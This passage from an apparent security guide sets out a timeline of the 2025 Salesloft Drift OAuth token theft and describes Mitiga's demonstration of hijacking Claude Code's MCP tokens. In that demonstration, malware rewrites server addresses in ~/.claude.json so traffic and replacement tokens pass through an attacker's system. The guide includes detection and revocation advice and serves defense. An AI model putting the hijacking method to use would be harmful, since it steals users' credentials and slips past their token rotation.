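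The dates come from Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce's *Security Advisories* and Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The thief gets into Salesloft's GitHub account and studies its systems |
| August 8 to 18 | The thief uses Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
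| August 9 | The thief uses other Drift tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens |
| August 27 | Salesforce announces that it has disabled the connection to Drift |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the mail tokens; Salesforce disables all Salesloft connections |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

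The revocation on August 20 appears to have ended the thief's access to Salesforce, since none of these accounts describes later use of those tokens. But Salesloft first told customers that the theft affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, so customers who used only Drift's email connection had no reason to revoke it. Eight days later, Google announced that the thief had also stolen tokens for that connection. Google revoked them and disabled the connection. The August 20 revocation hadn't covered the email tokens, though Larsen and colleagues don't report any use of them after August 9.

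Salesloft ended the OAuth connections for all customers at once by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated every affected token. It couldn't revoke the API keys that some customers had given Drift to connect a service, so it told those customers to revoke the keys themselves at each provider. Anyone who missed the message might have left a stolen key working after Drift went offline.

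The thief also searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers had stored these in Salesforce, for example in support requests, and revoking Drift's tokens did not disable them. Google's researchers advised customers to search their Salesforce records for such secrets and revoke any they found. The thief deleted some records of the searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still investigate what they had lost.

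Users of a hosted agent can prepare for a similar theft by adding to the inventory any passwords and keys in records the agent can read. These secrets won't appear in the agent's list of connections, but they will also need revoking if a thief gets the agent's access.

### Claude Code and the altered settings file

Replacing a stolen token can give the attacker the new one. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) demonstrates this with Anthropic's coding agent, which stores the addresses of its MCP servers and the OAuth tokens for them in `~/.claude.json`. In the demonstration, malicious software on the user's machine changes an address so that requests pass through the attacker's system on their way to the real service.

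The altered address sends the connection through the attacker's system, where the attacker can copy the token. The connection still works, so the user sees nothing unusual. The malicious software restores the altered address each time Claude Code starts, so a user who suspects theft, replaces the token and continues working will send the new token through the attacker's system too. The service's log may show only a valid user with a valid token.

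The security company Mitiga reported the attack to Anthropic on April 10, 2026. Mitiga says Anthropic replied two days later that the report was out of scope because the user first has to give consent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* describes the reply similarly. Mitiga calls the decision defensible, since an attacker who can run software on someone's machine can do many other things. But it argues that this attack is worse than an ordinary theft because it still works after the usual response. Mitiga tested its own demonstration and doesn't report any victims or give a range of affected versions.

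Anthropic's position about where the fault lies is reasonable, but it means users shouldn't wait for an update to fix this. They can revoke the old grant from another machine straight away, but they should remove the malicious software and the altered settings before they approve a new token.

A user can check for the alteration by comparing each server address in `~/.claude.json` with the one the service publishes. An address that points to the user's own machine is suspicious unless the user set it up. After correcting any wrong address, the user should restart Claude Code and check again, because an address that changes back means the malicious software is still running. An unchanged address doesn't prove the machine is clean, so the user should also check the service's log for activity they don't recognise. Since `~/.claude.json` may contain live tokens, they should read it themselves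 and not paste it into a chat.
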